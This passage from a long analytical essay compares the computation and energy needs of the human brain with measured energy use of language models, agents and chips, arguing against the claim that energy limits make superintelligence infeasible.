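| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | each of 8,000 synapses on every neuron | about 10²¹ |

All three rows describe the same brain, and simulating it in finer detail would take far more computation. In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated 10²⁵ FLOP/s for a simulation that includes the chemistry of the cell's metabolism, 10²⁷ for one that tracks the states of protein complexes, and 10⁴³ for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith reports that when people at a workshop on brain emulation were asked informally which level would be enough, most chose something between networks of spiking neurons (10¹⁸) and metabolism (10²⁵), so even among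 enthusiasts the range covered a factor of ten million.

A third approach is to estimate how much computation it would take to do the same job as the tissue, regardless of how the tissue does it. Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, with a billion calculations a second. He scaled this up to the whole brain and got 10¹⁴ calculations a second.

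Reproducing a function can take much less computation than simulating the mechanism behind it. Carlsmith describes a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions. Researchers think its electrical behaviour amounts to a few mathematical operations, such as a logarithm and a multiplication. A program could do these operations directly, without simulating any ion channels.

The estimated power needed to simulate a human brain depends heavily on the choice of model. Nugent and Molter (2014), in *AHaH Computing*, scaled up two large computing projects of their day to human size, assuming perfect scaling. IBM's simulation of a billion neurons, about as many as in a cat's cortex, would need just over 7 gigawatts to run at that size in real time. A Google neural network that learned from YouTube videos had a billion connections and drew about 320 kilowatts. With as many connections as the human cortex,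 it would need 48 gigawatts. Blue Brain's simulation, scaled up in the same way and corrected for its slowness, would need 81 terawatts, more than 10,000 times the IBM figure. Nugent and Molter were arguing for a new type of chip, so they had no reason to understate the power that ordinary computers would need.

### Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹

In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers used one of the higher estimates to argue that a technological singularity is unlikely this century. He thought Kurzweil had relied on outdated neuroscience. Kurzweil multiplied neurons, synapses and firing rate, which treats a dendrite as a passive cable. Neuroscientists had known for some years that dendrites produce spikes, but they lacked the data to show that these spikes matter for processing information until 2013. Dettmers concluded that a single neuron resembles a small convolutional network,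 the kind of neural network that was then best at recognising images.

His figure can be written as one long multiplication:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

The first number is the number of neurons in the brain, and the second is how many times a second each neuron completes a cycle of receiving and firing. The first bracket is 10,000 synapses over five time steps. The second is 50 dendrites with five branches each, also over five time steps. He chose five because people take roughly 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, or 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video.

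The total was nearly two million times what he considered the practical speed of the fastest supercomputer in 2013. He called this total a lower bound because it leaves out learning, gene regulation, signalling between proteins and the brain's non-neuronal cells. His conclusion of "unlikely this century" also required a separate argument that practical computing power would grow too slowly.

Critics object that multiplying 10,000 synapses by 250 branches means doing a separate calculation for every pairing, although most synapses are nowhere near most branches. A distant branch can affect the rest of the cell only through some summary of its activity. One calculation per synapse and one per branch would be enough, along with a running record of the neuron's state instead of going back over five past steps each time. This would cut the operations per neuron per cycle from 62.5 million to about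 10,250, and the total to 1.8 × 10¹⁷.

Carlsmith gives a similar argument from Dario Amodei, one of the project's technical advisers. A dendrite branches like a tree, so it can't contain more junctions than inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 FLOPs to model without dendrites and 1,120 with ten dendrites that each do their own processing. One of the experts he consulted was not persuaded. Dendrites would also add relatively more computation if a program had to update them every millisecond but updated synapses only when a spike arrived.

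The figure of 200 cycles a second is also doubtful, at least as an average firing rate. Carlsmith cites a calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. An average of 13 would use more than the whole body does.

Dettmers wanted to show that something cannot be done, so he needed to estimate the least computation it could require. Simulating the tissue step by step gives an amount that would be enough if the model were right, but the algorithm the tissue runs may need far less. Dettmers warned readers to be very sceptical of any forecast of AI that relies on brain simulations, because the simulations do nothing useful, such as recognising objects. He was criticising optimists, but the warning applies equally to the energy argument.

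### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith's report is the most thorough attempt to estimate how much computation would match a brain. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He compared the question to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge across the river is made of steel. By studying the steel bridge, you might work out that 100,000 bricks would do the same job, but you wouldn't know the smallest number that could work.

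He looked for "enough" in four ways:

- The mechanistic method models how brain cells signal to each other, on the principle that whatever happens inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals the cell sends out. Synapses need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, as above, and the decisions of neurons to fire need about the same. Several experts thought that learning would roughly double the cost.
- The functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gave this less weight, since the retina may not be typical.
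- The limit method divides the brain's power by the least energy that physics allows for an operation.
- The communication method starts from how much information moves around the brain. One estimate of this kind, by the research group AI Impacts, comes to between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He also warned that the right software may be very hard to create, and that the experts willing to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

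The best evidence for a high estimate came in 2020, when a team led by David Beniaguev trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers to do this accurately. Carlsmith calculates that this takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron, or 2 × 10²¹ for a brain. When the team removed the effects of a single type of receptor, one hidden layer was enough, so that receptor accounted for nearly all the difficulty. Carlsmith was cautious about relying on one unpublished result, and the team thought a smaller network might work.

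### A ceiling from physics

The limit method causes a problem for Stiefel and Coggan that neither they nor Carlsmith mention. Erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit. Sandberg divided the brain's 20 watts by this minimum and found that a brain can do at most 1.6 × 10²² irreversible operations a second. He used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, but the standard formula gives about 3 × 10⁻²¹ at body temperature, so the ceiling should be nearer 7 × 10²¹. At the 12 watts Stiefel and Coggan allow, it is 4 × 10²¹.

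The Blue Brain simulation, scaled up to a human brain in real time, takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s, a hundred times more than that ceiling. A brain could do that much computation only if most of its operations were reversible, meaning that they destroyed no information. Otherwise, most of the simulation's arithmetic has no counterpart in the brain, and a machine could match the brain's computation with much less than the energy argument assumes.

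Physics constrains the minimum far less. Sandberg cites a study of simple model neurons that lost about one bit of information per spike. At one spike a second per neuron, a brain would discard only 10¹¹ bits a second, which could take less than a billionth of a watt. He calls this "a *very* weak bound".

### Sandberg's reply to Krauss

Sandberg made these calculations in 2016 while answering Krauss, who had estimated that a computer equivalent to a human mind would need 10 terawatts. Computers then used about 25 billionths of a joule per operation on average, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 10²² on more efficient graphics chips. The only similar estimate Sandberg knew of came from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who suggested that the brain's processors might be its individual proteins. Sandberg found this hard to believe, because a graphics chip could already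 transcribe speech fairly well, yet Krauss's figure implied that it had only a hundred-billionth of a brain's computing power.

He then objected to the whole method, because assuming a number of operations and converting it into energy "will give you any answer you want". People who think that only the conscious stream of information matters could start from 40 bits a second or less. Sandberg himself once used 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, to be on the safe side.

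He mainly argues that the amount of computation a task needs depends on the level at which a system does it. A computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person takes about an hour. The person has to read each item, hold it in mind, compare it with others and move it, and each step uses vast numbers of neurons. The computer stores the items compactly and compares them directly.

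At the power levels Stiefel and Coggan give, a 12-watt brain uses 43,200 joules in an hour. A 150-watt laptop processor uses 0.15 joules in a millisecond, which is a generous allowance for this task. The computer is therefore nearly 300,000 times as efficient as the brain at this task, although the energy argument implies that it is trillions of times less efficient.

Sandberg had no doubt that biological neurons could be wired to sort quickly, but human thought can't use its own circuits that way. It runs on top of them, at a slower and more general level. He expected AI designed from scratch to work directly with higher-level representations, without billions of neural firings underneath. He thought simplifying the neuron could save a factor of a hundred, and purpose-built chips another factor of ten to a hundred.

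Computers can also do some useful things that brains probably cannot do directly. Inverting a large matrix, for example, needs information from every part of a network at once. A brain has to approximate this calculation with signals passed between neighbouring cells.

Sandberg's examples of quick learning now look dated. A network of the time could learn to recognise objects in a week, and another had learnt to complete analogies from 1.6 billion snippets of text in 85 minutes, faster than any child. He admitted that both tasks were narrow. He concluded only that the brain proves a system that efficient can exist, and that other systems could be far better or far worse. He added that an energy estimate would have to be much tighter than these to reassure anyone that something can't happen.

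### Why the complexity might be necessary

Sorting is an easy example for Sandberg's side because it is the kind of task people built computers to do. Stiefel and Coggan prefer the example of laying a footpath, which takes spatial planning, several tools and a variety of materials. They thought even this was beyond any AI system in 2023. Their complaint that clever algorithms lack robustness and flexibility is more convincing for that kind of work.

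Dettmers based his version of the argument on evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, and he cited evidence that each species has about as many neurons as its diet can support. He argued that natural selection would therefore have removed wasteful computation long ago. He called the hope of matching the brain with much less computing power "rather arrogant", given that nobody knows how the brain learns. He granted some truth to the familiar reply that aeroplanes fly without copying birds, but asked how anyone knows which details to leave out.

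Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, made a more precise version of this argument. He expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's method uses most of the brain and is close to the most efficient possible. If so, a machine that had to do everything a person can do would still need roughly as much computation as a brain, even if it had shortcuts for a thousand other tasks.

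This is a serious argument, but it supports a smaller number than the energy argument needs. Evolution favored brains that used little energy and few cells, and it had to build them from slow, noisy parts that also keep themselves alive. A brain that is efficient by those standards may still do many things that a computer can skip. Even if the brain wastes no computation, this only shows that a machine needs as much computation as a brain does, which could well be 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Christiano's view is consistent with Carlsmith's range.

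Much of the disagreement comes down to where people start. Carlsmith found that some experts take a simple model as the default and ask for proof that it leaves out something important. Others start from the full biology and want proof that each simplification is safe. Very little evidence exists that would satisfy either group, but some experiments could provide it:

- Beniaguev's team proposed teaching a single cortical neuron to do something that supposedly needs a large network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates. Christiano was very sceptical that it would work.
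- A faithful simulation of a simple animal would let researchers remove details one at a time until the behaviour changed. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had made a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.
- A machine that showed broad and robust human-level ability on 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would refute the premise outright.

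More data about the brain may not be enough. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502 microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter anything. They found interesting patterns but couldn't work out from them how the chip processed information.

One success in the third test would settle the question, but failures could always be due to bad software. Dettmers complains that the claim of better algorithms is unfalsifiable. That is fair, but it also means that anyone who calls the claim false is making a prediction about every algorithm not yet invented.

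### The Erasi equation with different brains

The Erasi equation gives much lower energy figures with these estimates than with the Blue Brain simulation. The table assumes the energy efficiency of the supercomputer Frontier, which performs 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 21 megawatts, or about 12.5 trillionths of a joule per FLOP. It also keeps the threefold margin of superiority.

| Brains to match | At 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain | At 10¹⁵ | At 10¹⁷ |
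|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370 watts | 37 kilowatts | 3.7 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 3.7 megawatts | 370 megawatts | 37 gigawatts |
| 1 million | 370 megawatts | 37 gigawatts | 3.7 terawatts |
| 8 billion | 3 terawatts | 300 terawatts | 30,000 terawatts |

The relative efficiency f falls from 2.7 × 10¹³ in the article to about 10 in the first column, 1,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third. On these figures, a machine three times as capable as one person would need at most a few megawatts. On Dettmers's estimate it would need 40 gigawatts, about 3% of American generating capacity. That is too much for any single computer today, but thousands of times less than the article's optimistic case.

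These figures assume that the hardware runs at its rated speed. Carlsmith's estimates also assume that memory and communication keep up with the processors, and in practice they often don't. If the processors were idle nine-tenths of the time, every entry would be ten times higher. But Frontier's rating is for 64-bit arithmetic, and Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough for a synapse. Arithmetic with 8 bits should take much less energy. The equation also covers only running a machine, not training it. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites took about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹ to train.

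The choice of row matters more than any of these corrections. Going from the lowest brain estimate to the highest multiplies the power by 10,000, while going from one brain to all of them multiplies it by 8 billion. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, all of America's generating capacity could run a machine that outdid 32 million people by the required margin. Outdoing all 8 billion people by that margin would take two and a half times that capacity even at the lowest estimate. The energy argument therefore holds even if f is much lower, but only if a superintelligence has to outdo all of humanity put together.

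### Is all of humanity the right benchmark?

Stiefel and Coggan did not invent this standard. A Quartz article on AI's need for electricity also describes superintelligence as surpassing the cognitive abilities of all humans combined. The standard makes some sense, since no individual could have produced modern science or a power grid.

But adding up brains is a poor measure of what a society can think. Most of what 8 billion brains do is private and repetitive, such as seeing, walking and following conversations. Billions of people learn the same arithmetic separately. A machine doesn't have to repeat all this to make the same discoveries. A machine equal to the 8 million brains that Stiefel and Coggan counted in their preprint, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, would take about a quarter of American capacity.

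Their comparison with apes, from which they took the margin of three, also suggests that less computation would be enough. Humans outdid chimpanzees without any one person having a brain as large as all chimpanzee brains combined. If a threefold difference between individuals puts us so far ahead, a machine with three times the computation of a human brain should be similarly far ahead of us.

They could answer that a lone human isn't very impressive either, and that our lead over chimpanzees comes from culture, which takes many brains to build. This is true, but each new person inherits that culture without repeating the thinking that produced it, and a machine that can read could do the same.

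How much computation a machine needs depends on what it is supposed to do. To replace every human mind at once, it might need something like the amount in the bottom row of the table. Good's intelligence explosion requires much less, because his machine only has to be better than people at designing machines. The farmers, miners and power workers whom chip designers and programmers rely on would still be there, so the machine would only have to outperform the engineers and researchers in one field. If the computation of ten thousand of their brains were enough, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, and somebody had written the software, the machine could run on 370 megawatts, a little over a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

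## How much energy do today's AI systems use for the work they do?

People can now test the energy argument's prediction by measuring how much power a computer uses. A 12-watt brain uses 12 watt-hours in an hour of thought. With f corrected to 6.75 × 10¹², the argument predicts that a computer would need 81 terawatt-hours to do the same thinking, about what nine large nuclear reactors produce in a year. At that rate, having a computer draft a letter would take more electricity than anyone could pay for.

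Companies sell this kind of work to anyone with an internet connection. The systems that do it are mostly large language models (LLMs), programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and then produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Several groups measured or estimated their energy use in 2025 and 2026.

### A single prompt

The most thorough measurement comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. They took readings from the machines that serve the public, and counted the AI chips, supporting processors and memory, idle reserve machines, and overheads such as cooling. They left out training, the outside networks that carry the prompt, and the user's phone or computer. A narrower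 count, of the kind earlier studies used, would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Because the 0.24 figure is a median, it doesn't show how much energy the longest prompts use.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours (quoted in Willison, 2025). He gave no method, so nobody outside the company can tell what the figure covers. Independent estimates are close to his. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 watt-hours in 2025, based on the likely size of the model. Epoch's later figure, given in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), is about 0.6 watt-hours for the reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model.

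A brain uses 0.24 watt-hours in 72 seconds and 0.6 watt-hours in three minutes. Most people would need at least three minutes to write a few good paragraphs answering a question, so the computer uses about as much energy as the brain for this job, or less.

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, reached a similar result by comparing energy per word. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a brain running on 20 watts uses 6 joules per word. In public benchmarks, 12 LLMs used less. Speech is a crude measure of thought, so Olin-Ammentorp also compared the signals that pass through synapses with the operations that chips perform. By this measure, the brain handles between 3.5 and 35 trillion signals per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey performed fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, although some reached that figure. The brain is therefore more efficient than most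 of these chips, but its advantage is far smaller than trillions to one.

### Reasoning and batching

Energy use rises quickly when a model works through a problem before it answers. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) compares two uses of one open model, Qwen 3 32B, which can answer with or without this reasoning. A response took 95 joules without reasoning and 2,192 joules in problem solving, which is 23 times as much. Most of the increase came from longer answers, but each token also took about twice as much energy.

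Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured a whole server with two graphics chips, which ran a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). One of their tests used problems from the AIME, an American contest that gives strong school students three hours for 15 problems. With its reasoning switched on, the model used 313 kilojoules, or 87 watt-hours, on an average problem. A student who spends 12 minutes on a problem uses 8.6 kilojoules of brain energy, so the server used 36 times as much. (This compares attempts, since the team measured energy and did not mark the answers.)

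Much of that gap arises because the server worked on one request at a time. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes about the same energy for one user as for twenty. Commercial services therefore save energy by handling many requests together (batching). When Luo and colleagues sent the same server a steady stream of chat requests, it processed up to about 20 at once, and the energy per token fell to 0.92 joules, from nearly 30 in the contest problems. At that rate, the 10,506 tokens of an average AIME answer would take 9.7 kilojoules. Doubling this to allow for the extra energy that long answers need gives about 20 kilojoules, a little over twice what the student's brain uses.

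Batching explains why published figures for similar tasks differ so much. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline et al., 2026) reports that benchmarks overstate the energy use of commercial services by 4 to 20 times because they leave out savings like those from batching.

The brain has an advantage over the server because it is efficient while serving a single user. Assuming two tokens per word, the server used about 60 joules per word when it worked on one problem, ten times the brain's 6, but under 2 when it processed problems in batches. Olin-Ammentorp attributes the server's inefficiency on single problems to memory. The brain's synapses hold an estimated 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest memory on any of the 170 chips was 288 gigabytes.

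### Agents

An AI agent is an LLM that works in a loop. It plans a step, runs a command or edits a file, and uses the result to choose the next step, often dozens of times per user request. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied eight leading models on coding tasks and found that agents use far more tokens than a chat about code or a single attempt at a coding problem.

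Luo and colleagues ran an agent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. Each task took an average of 2,989 kilojoules, or 0.83 kilowatt-hours. The server drew about 1,400 watts, so an average run lasted around 35 minutes. The graphics chips sat almost idle while the agent ran tests and commands, but the rest of the server kept drawing power. This is the best direct measurement of an agent's energy use, but the server was working for only one user at a time.

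Nobody outside the companies can measure the leading commercial agents in this way. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) instead estimated the energy per token and multiplied it by the number of tokens he had used in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His median session used an estimated 41 watt-hours.

In August 2026 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather did the same for eight weeks of much heavier use, in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens. The text he saw made up 0.4% of those tokens. About 96% were earlier parts of the work that the model reprocessed at every step, which takes a fraction of the energy that new text does. Three published methods of converting tokens to energy gave totals between 70 and 330 kilowatt-hours, and his best estimate was 170. That is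 about 150 watt-hours per prompt, or 600 times the energy of a median chat prompt.

Hausfather also cites a calculator by the writer Andy Masley, which gives 459 watt-hours for an agent session of 100,000 tokens. That is over 60 times as much energy per token as Couch's estimate. Hausfather attributes the differences between the estimates to how people use agents, but that can't fully explain such a large gap per token. Masley and Couch may count repeated text differently, and no one can say whose figure is more accurate until Anthropic publishes its own.

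The table converts these amounts into the time a 12-watt brain would take to use the same energy.

| Task | Energy | Equivalent brain time |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, measured | 0.24 Wh | 72 seconds |
| Average ChatGPT query, OpenAI's figure | 0.34 Wh | 1.7 minutes |
| Problem-solving answer, Qwen 3 32B | 0.61 Wh | 3 minutes |
| Claude Code session, Couch's median | 41 Wh | 3.4 hours |
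| AIME problem with reasoning, no batching | 87 Wh | 7 hours |
| Claude Code session, Hausfather's median | 600 Wh | 50 hours |
| SWE-bench task, no batching | 830 Wh | 69 hours |

### A day of skilled work

The brain time in the table is not the time a person would need for the same task, so a fair comparison requires a conversion between tokens and human work. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a human working day corresponds to somewhere between the low millions and the low tens of millions of tokens, and reports that some current agents for analysis and software seem to fall within that range.

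Suppose a day's work takes an AI agent ten million tokens. Hausfather's use averaged 53 watt-hours per million tokens, so the agent would need about 530 watt-hours. Olin-Ammentorp puts the power use of the human body at about 100 watts, and Hausfather's laptop draws about 50 watts.

| Over an eight-hour day | Energy |
|---|---|
| Brain at 12 watts | 96 Wh |
| Whole body at 100 watts | 800 Wh |
| The worker's laptop | 400 Wh |
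| AI agent, ten million tokens | 530 Wh (220 to 1,030) |
| Computer, if f were 6.75 × 10¹² | 650 terawatt-hours |

On these figures, the agent uses five or six times as much energy as the brain and about two-thirds as much as the body. The conversion rate is little more than an informed guess, so the ratio could easily be off by a factor of ten. The agent would use half as much energy as the brain with 2 million tokens and the lowest energy estimate, and 32 times as much with 30 million tokens and the highest. On the server that Luo and colleagues measured, the agent used 69 times as much energy as a programmer's brain would, assuming the programmer would need an hour to fix an average SWE-bench fault.

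Even 69 is about a hundred billion times smaller than the corrected f. No plausible change to the token count or the energy per token could make up that difference.

The comparison does not show that replacing people with agents would save energy, because the worker eats whether or not a machine does the job, and someone still has to instruct the agent and check the results. A joule of electricity also takes different resources to produce than a joule of food. The energy argument, however, depends only on the machine's own consumption, and an agent's 530 watt-hours is less electricity than a microwave oven uses in an hour.

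### Training a model and raising a person

None of this includes the energy used to make the model. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans does in a year. If this counts all their energy, including petrol and heating, at roughly 78,000 kilowatt-hours per person, the run took about 310 gigawatt-hours, which a large nuclear reactor produces in 13 days. A rough check gives a similar amount, since recent training runs at the leading companies involve about 10²⁶ FLOPs, which would take about 350 gigawatt-hours at the efficiency of the supercomputer Frontier.

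Companies use much more computing on experiments and on models they never release than on the final training run. At the three companies that Epoch AI charts, the final run took less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development. If xAI was similar, developing Grok 4 used over 1.2 terawatt-hours.

Altman thinks that critics who count this energy should also count the energy that goes into a person's upbringing. He made the point at a summit in India in February 2026, according to *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons unfair bleats Sam Altman* quotes him as saying that becoming smart takes "20 years of life and all of the food you eat". He also wanted to count the evolution and accumulated knowledge that each person inherits.

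A human body running at 100 watts uses about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years, which Olin-Ammentorp equates with the energy needed to train a fairly small model of 10 billion parameters. The final training run for Grok 4 used as much energy as about 14,000 people's bodies use by the age of 25. The energy used in evolution is harder to count for humans alone, because an LLM learns from human writing and so inherits much of the same history.

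Training a person therefore takes far less energy than training a model, but a company can run many copies of a trained model, while a person has only one career. Spread over 40 years of 230 working days, the 22 megawatt-hours used to train a person comes to 2.4 kilowatt-hours per working day. A model that took 1.2 terawatt-hours to develop would have to do about 500 million days of work to match that figure, which is as much as 2.2 million people do in a year.

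It is unknown whether any model does that much, because companies do not publish how many tokens a model produces in its lifetime. In a worked example of a firm that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model, Bistline and colleagues attribute between 32% and 56% of the emissions to training, depending on the lifetime they assume. If energy divides in the same proportions, including training raises the agent's total from 530 watt-hours to between 780 and 1,200. The person's total, including upbringing, is about 3,200 watt-hours. These totals are too uncertain to show whether the agent or the person is more efficient, but training clearly doesn't account for the missing factor of trillions.

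### Does this count as intelligence?

Stiefel and Coggan could accept all these measurements, because their test excludes success in limited domains and requires agency and adaptation. This defence has become harder to maintain as the domains have widened. Luo and colleagues used one model on one server for tests of chat, contest mathematics and software repair. Hausfather used agents to make games with his daughter and to run a large analysis of geographical data, which took 11 kilowatt-hours on his heaviest day. An agent that chooses each step based on the result of the last is doing at least something like adaptation, though within a task that somebody else has set.

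The exclusion also creates a problem for f. By the corrected figures, running one human brain's worth of computation takes 81 terawatts. AI worldwide draws tens of gigawatts. If the original f is right, all of that AI together does about a thousandth of one brain's computation, or less. Drafting, programming and solving mathematical problems would then need almost none of the computation a brain does, and a machine could take over most desk work without the amount that the energy argument assigns to it.

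Researchers in brain-inspired computing still consider the brain far more energy efficient. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, call brains "by far the most energy efficient computing devices that we know" and point out that the largest supercomputer draws over a million times more power without approximating human intelligence. Comparing power alone is misleading, because a large computer may serve many people at once. Their claim that the brain does things no LLM attempts is more serious, and the measurements above don't address it.

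The energy an AI agent uses for a day's work doesn't include the energy needed to make it better at that work. People often learn something from a single example and remember it, and a new employee is better at the job after a month. An LLM acquires most of its knowledge in a separate training phase that uses a lot of energy. An agent can keep notes as it works, but its parameters stay the same until the company trains it again.

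Physical skill is missing too. Chiel and colleagues cite Hans Moravec's observation that many things that are easy for people are hard for machines, and they think enthusiasts for self-driving cars underestimated how much the brain does during a drive to work. The brain's 12 watts power sight, balance and movement even when a person is sitting at a desk, so comparing it with a program that only handles text favours the program. A robot with its own onboard computer would also lose the energy savings from batching, because no other users would share its chip.

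Reliability is a problem in long tasks. While helping Hausfather with his energy study, Claude Code counted every file twice, which doubled the figure for his token use. He noticed only because the total looked too high. Mistakes and failed runs add to the energy used per success, and people have to spend time finding them. But even an agent that finished the day's work properly only once in a hundred attempts would use about 53 kilowatt-hours per success, roughly what two American homes use in a day.

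## How much more efficient can computers become?

The energy argument is based on the efficiency of present computers, so it weakens as computers become more efficient. *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the efficiency gain so far at 15 orders of magnitude over eight decades, or one doubling every 1.6 years. The trend can't continue forever, because physics sets a minimum on the energy that ordinary computation uses.

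### The Landauer limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out this minimum in 1961. One way to derive it is to imagine a memory cell as a box containing one gas molecule. The cell stores a 0 if the molecule is in the left half and a 1 if it is in the right half.

1. Erasing the cell means resetting it to 0 whatever it held before. To do this, remove the partition between the halves and slowly push a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half.
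2. A single molecule at temperature T in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
3. Adding up the work the piston does as the volume shrinks from V to V/2 gives kT ln 2.
4. The temperature has not changed, so the molecule has no more energy than it started with. All the work has left the box as heat.

Erasing one bit at room temperature (300 kelvin) releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A better mechanism can't lower this limit, because erasure turns a memory cell's two possible states into one, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much disorder as the cell loses.

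Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip released in 2022, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 250 million times the Landauer limit, but the comparison is misleading because each operation involves a great many bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) divides the H100's transistors by the number of operations it performs per clock tick, which gives about 148,000 transistors per operation. If a tenth of them switch at each tick, which is typical, the chip uses about 17,000 times the Landauer limit per switch. That figure includes the energy used by wires and memory. The LessWrong post counts only the transistor itself, at 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, or about a thousand times the limit.

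### Koomey's law

Jonathan Koomey found that the energy efficiency of computers doubled about every 1.6 years over the whole computer age up to about 2010, a trend now known as Koomey's law. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, he looked at the years after 2000 separately and found a slower doubling time of 2.6 years for computers working at full output. He attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors could also run at lower voltages, which let engineers pack more of them onto a chip without making it hotter.

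Two later measurements show faster progress than that. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar studied supercomputers from 2008 to 2023 in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (2024). Epoch AI reported in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) that the energy efficiency of AI chips doubles every two years, and in 2026 its *AI energy use* still put the improvement at roughly 40% a year.

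The newest chips may fall short of that rate. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog post based on figures from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, compares three generations of Nvidia chips at the same 8-bit precision. Operations per watt rose 47% from Hopper (the H100's generation) to Blackwell, and another 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. The combined increase is a factor of 2.7 in about four years, or 28% a year. These are second-hand figures for rated speed, so they are less reliable than Epoch's.

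| Hardware | Doubling time | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All computers, Koomey's original trend | 1.6 years | 76 times |
| All computers after 2000, at full output | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| Supercomputers, 2008–2023 | 2.3 years | 21 times |
| Leading AI chips, to 2024 | 2 years | 29 times |
| Nvidia's Hopper to Rubin, 8-bit | 2.8 years | 12 times |

Sandberg calculated in *Energy requirements of the singularity* that if efficiency kept improving at Koomey's original rate, computers would reach the Landauer limit around 2048. They have fallen well behind that schedule, and ordinary chips would have to stop improving some way short of the limit anyway.

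### How much room conventional chips have left

Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors store and move electric charge and lose most of its energy as heat each time they switch. Ho and his co-authors estimated how efficient such chips could ever become. They divided the energy of one operation into a part for switching transistors and a part for charging the wires between them:

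E = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

Q is the energy lost per switch, N is the number of switches per operation, C is the wire's capacitance per metre (how much charge it takes up), L is the length of wire per switch, and V is the voltage. They assumed that each switch also charges one wire. They ignored leakage, the current that escapes from idle transistors, after calculating that it would be small in most cases.

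They then estimated how far each quantity could fall, for operations on 4-bit numbers.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer limit, plus a margin so that heat doesn't flip bits at random |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A minimal 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, a tenth of them active; control circuits add more |
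| Capacitance per metre | 20 to 200 picofarads | No improvement since 2007; a tenfold gain is optimistic |
| Wire per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Smallest possible transistors at one end, the industry's plans for 2037 at the other |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 today |

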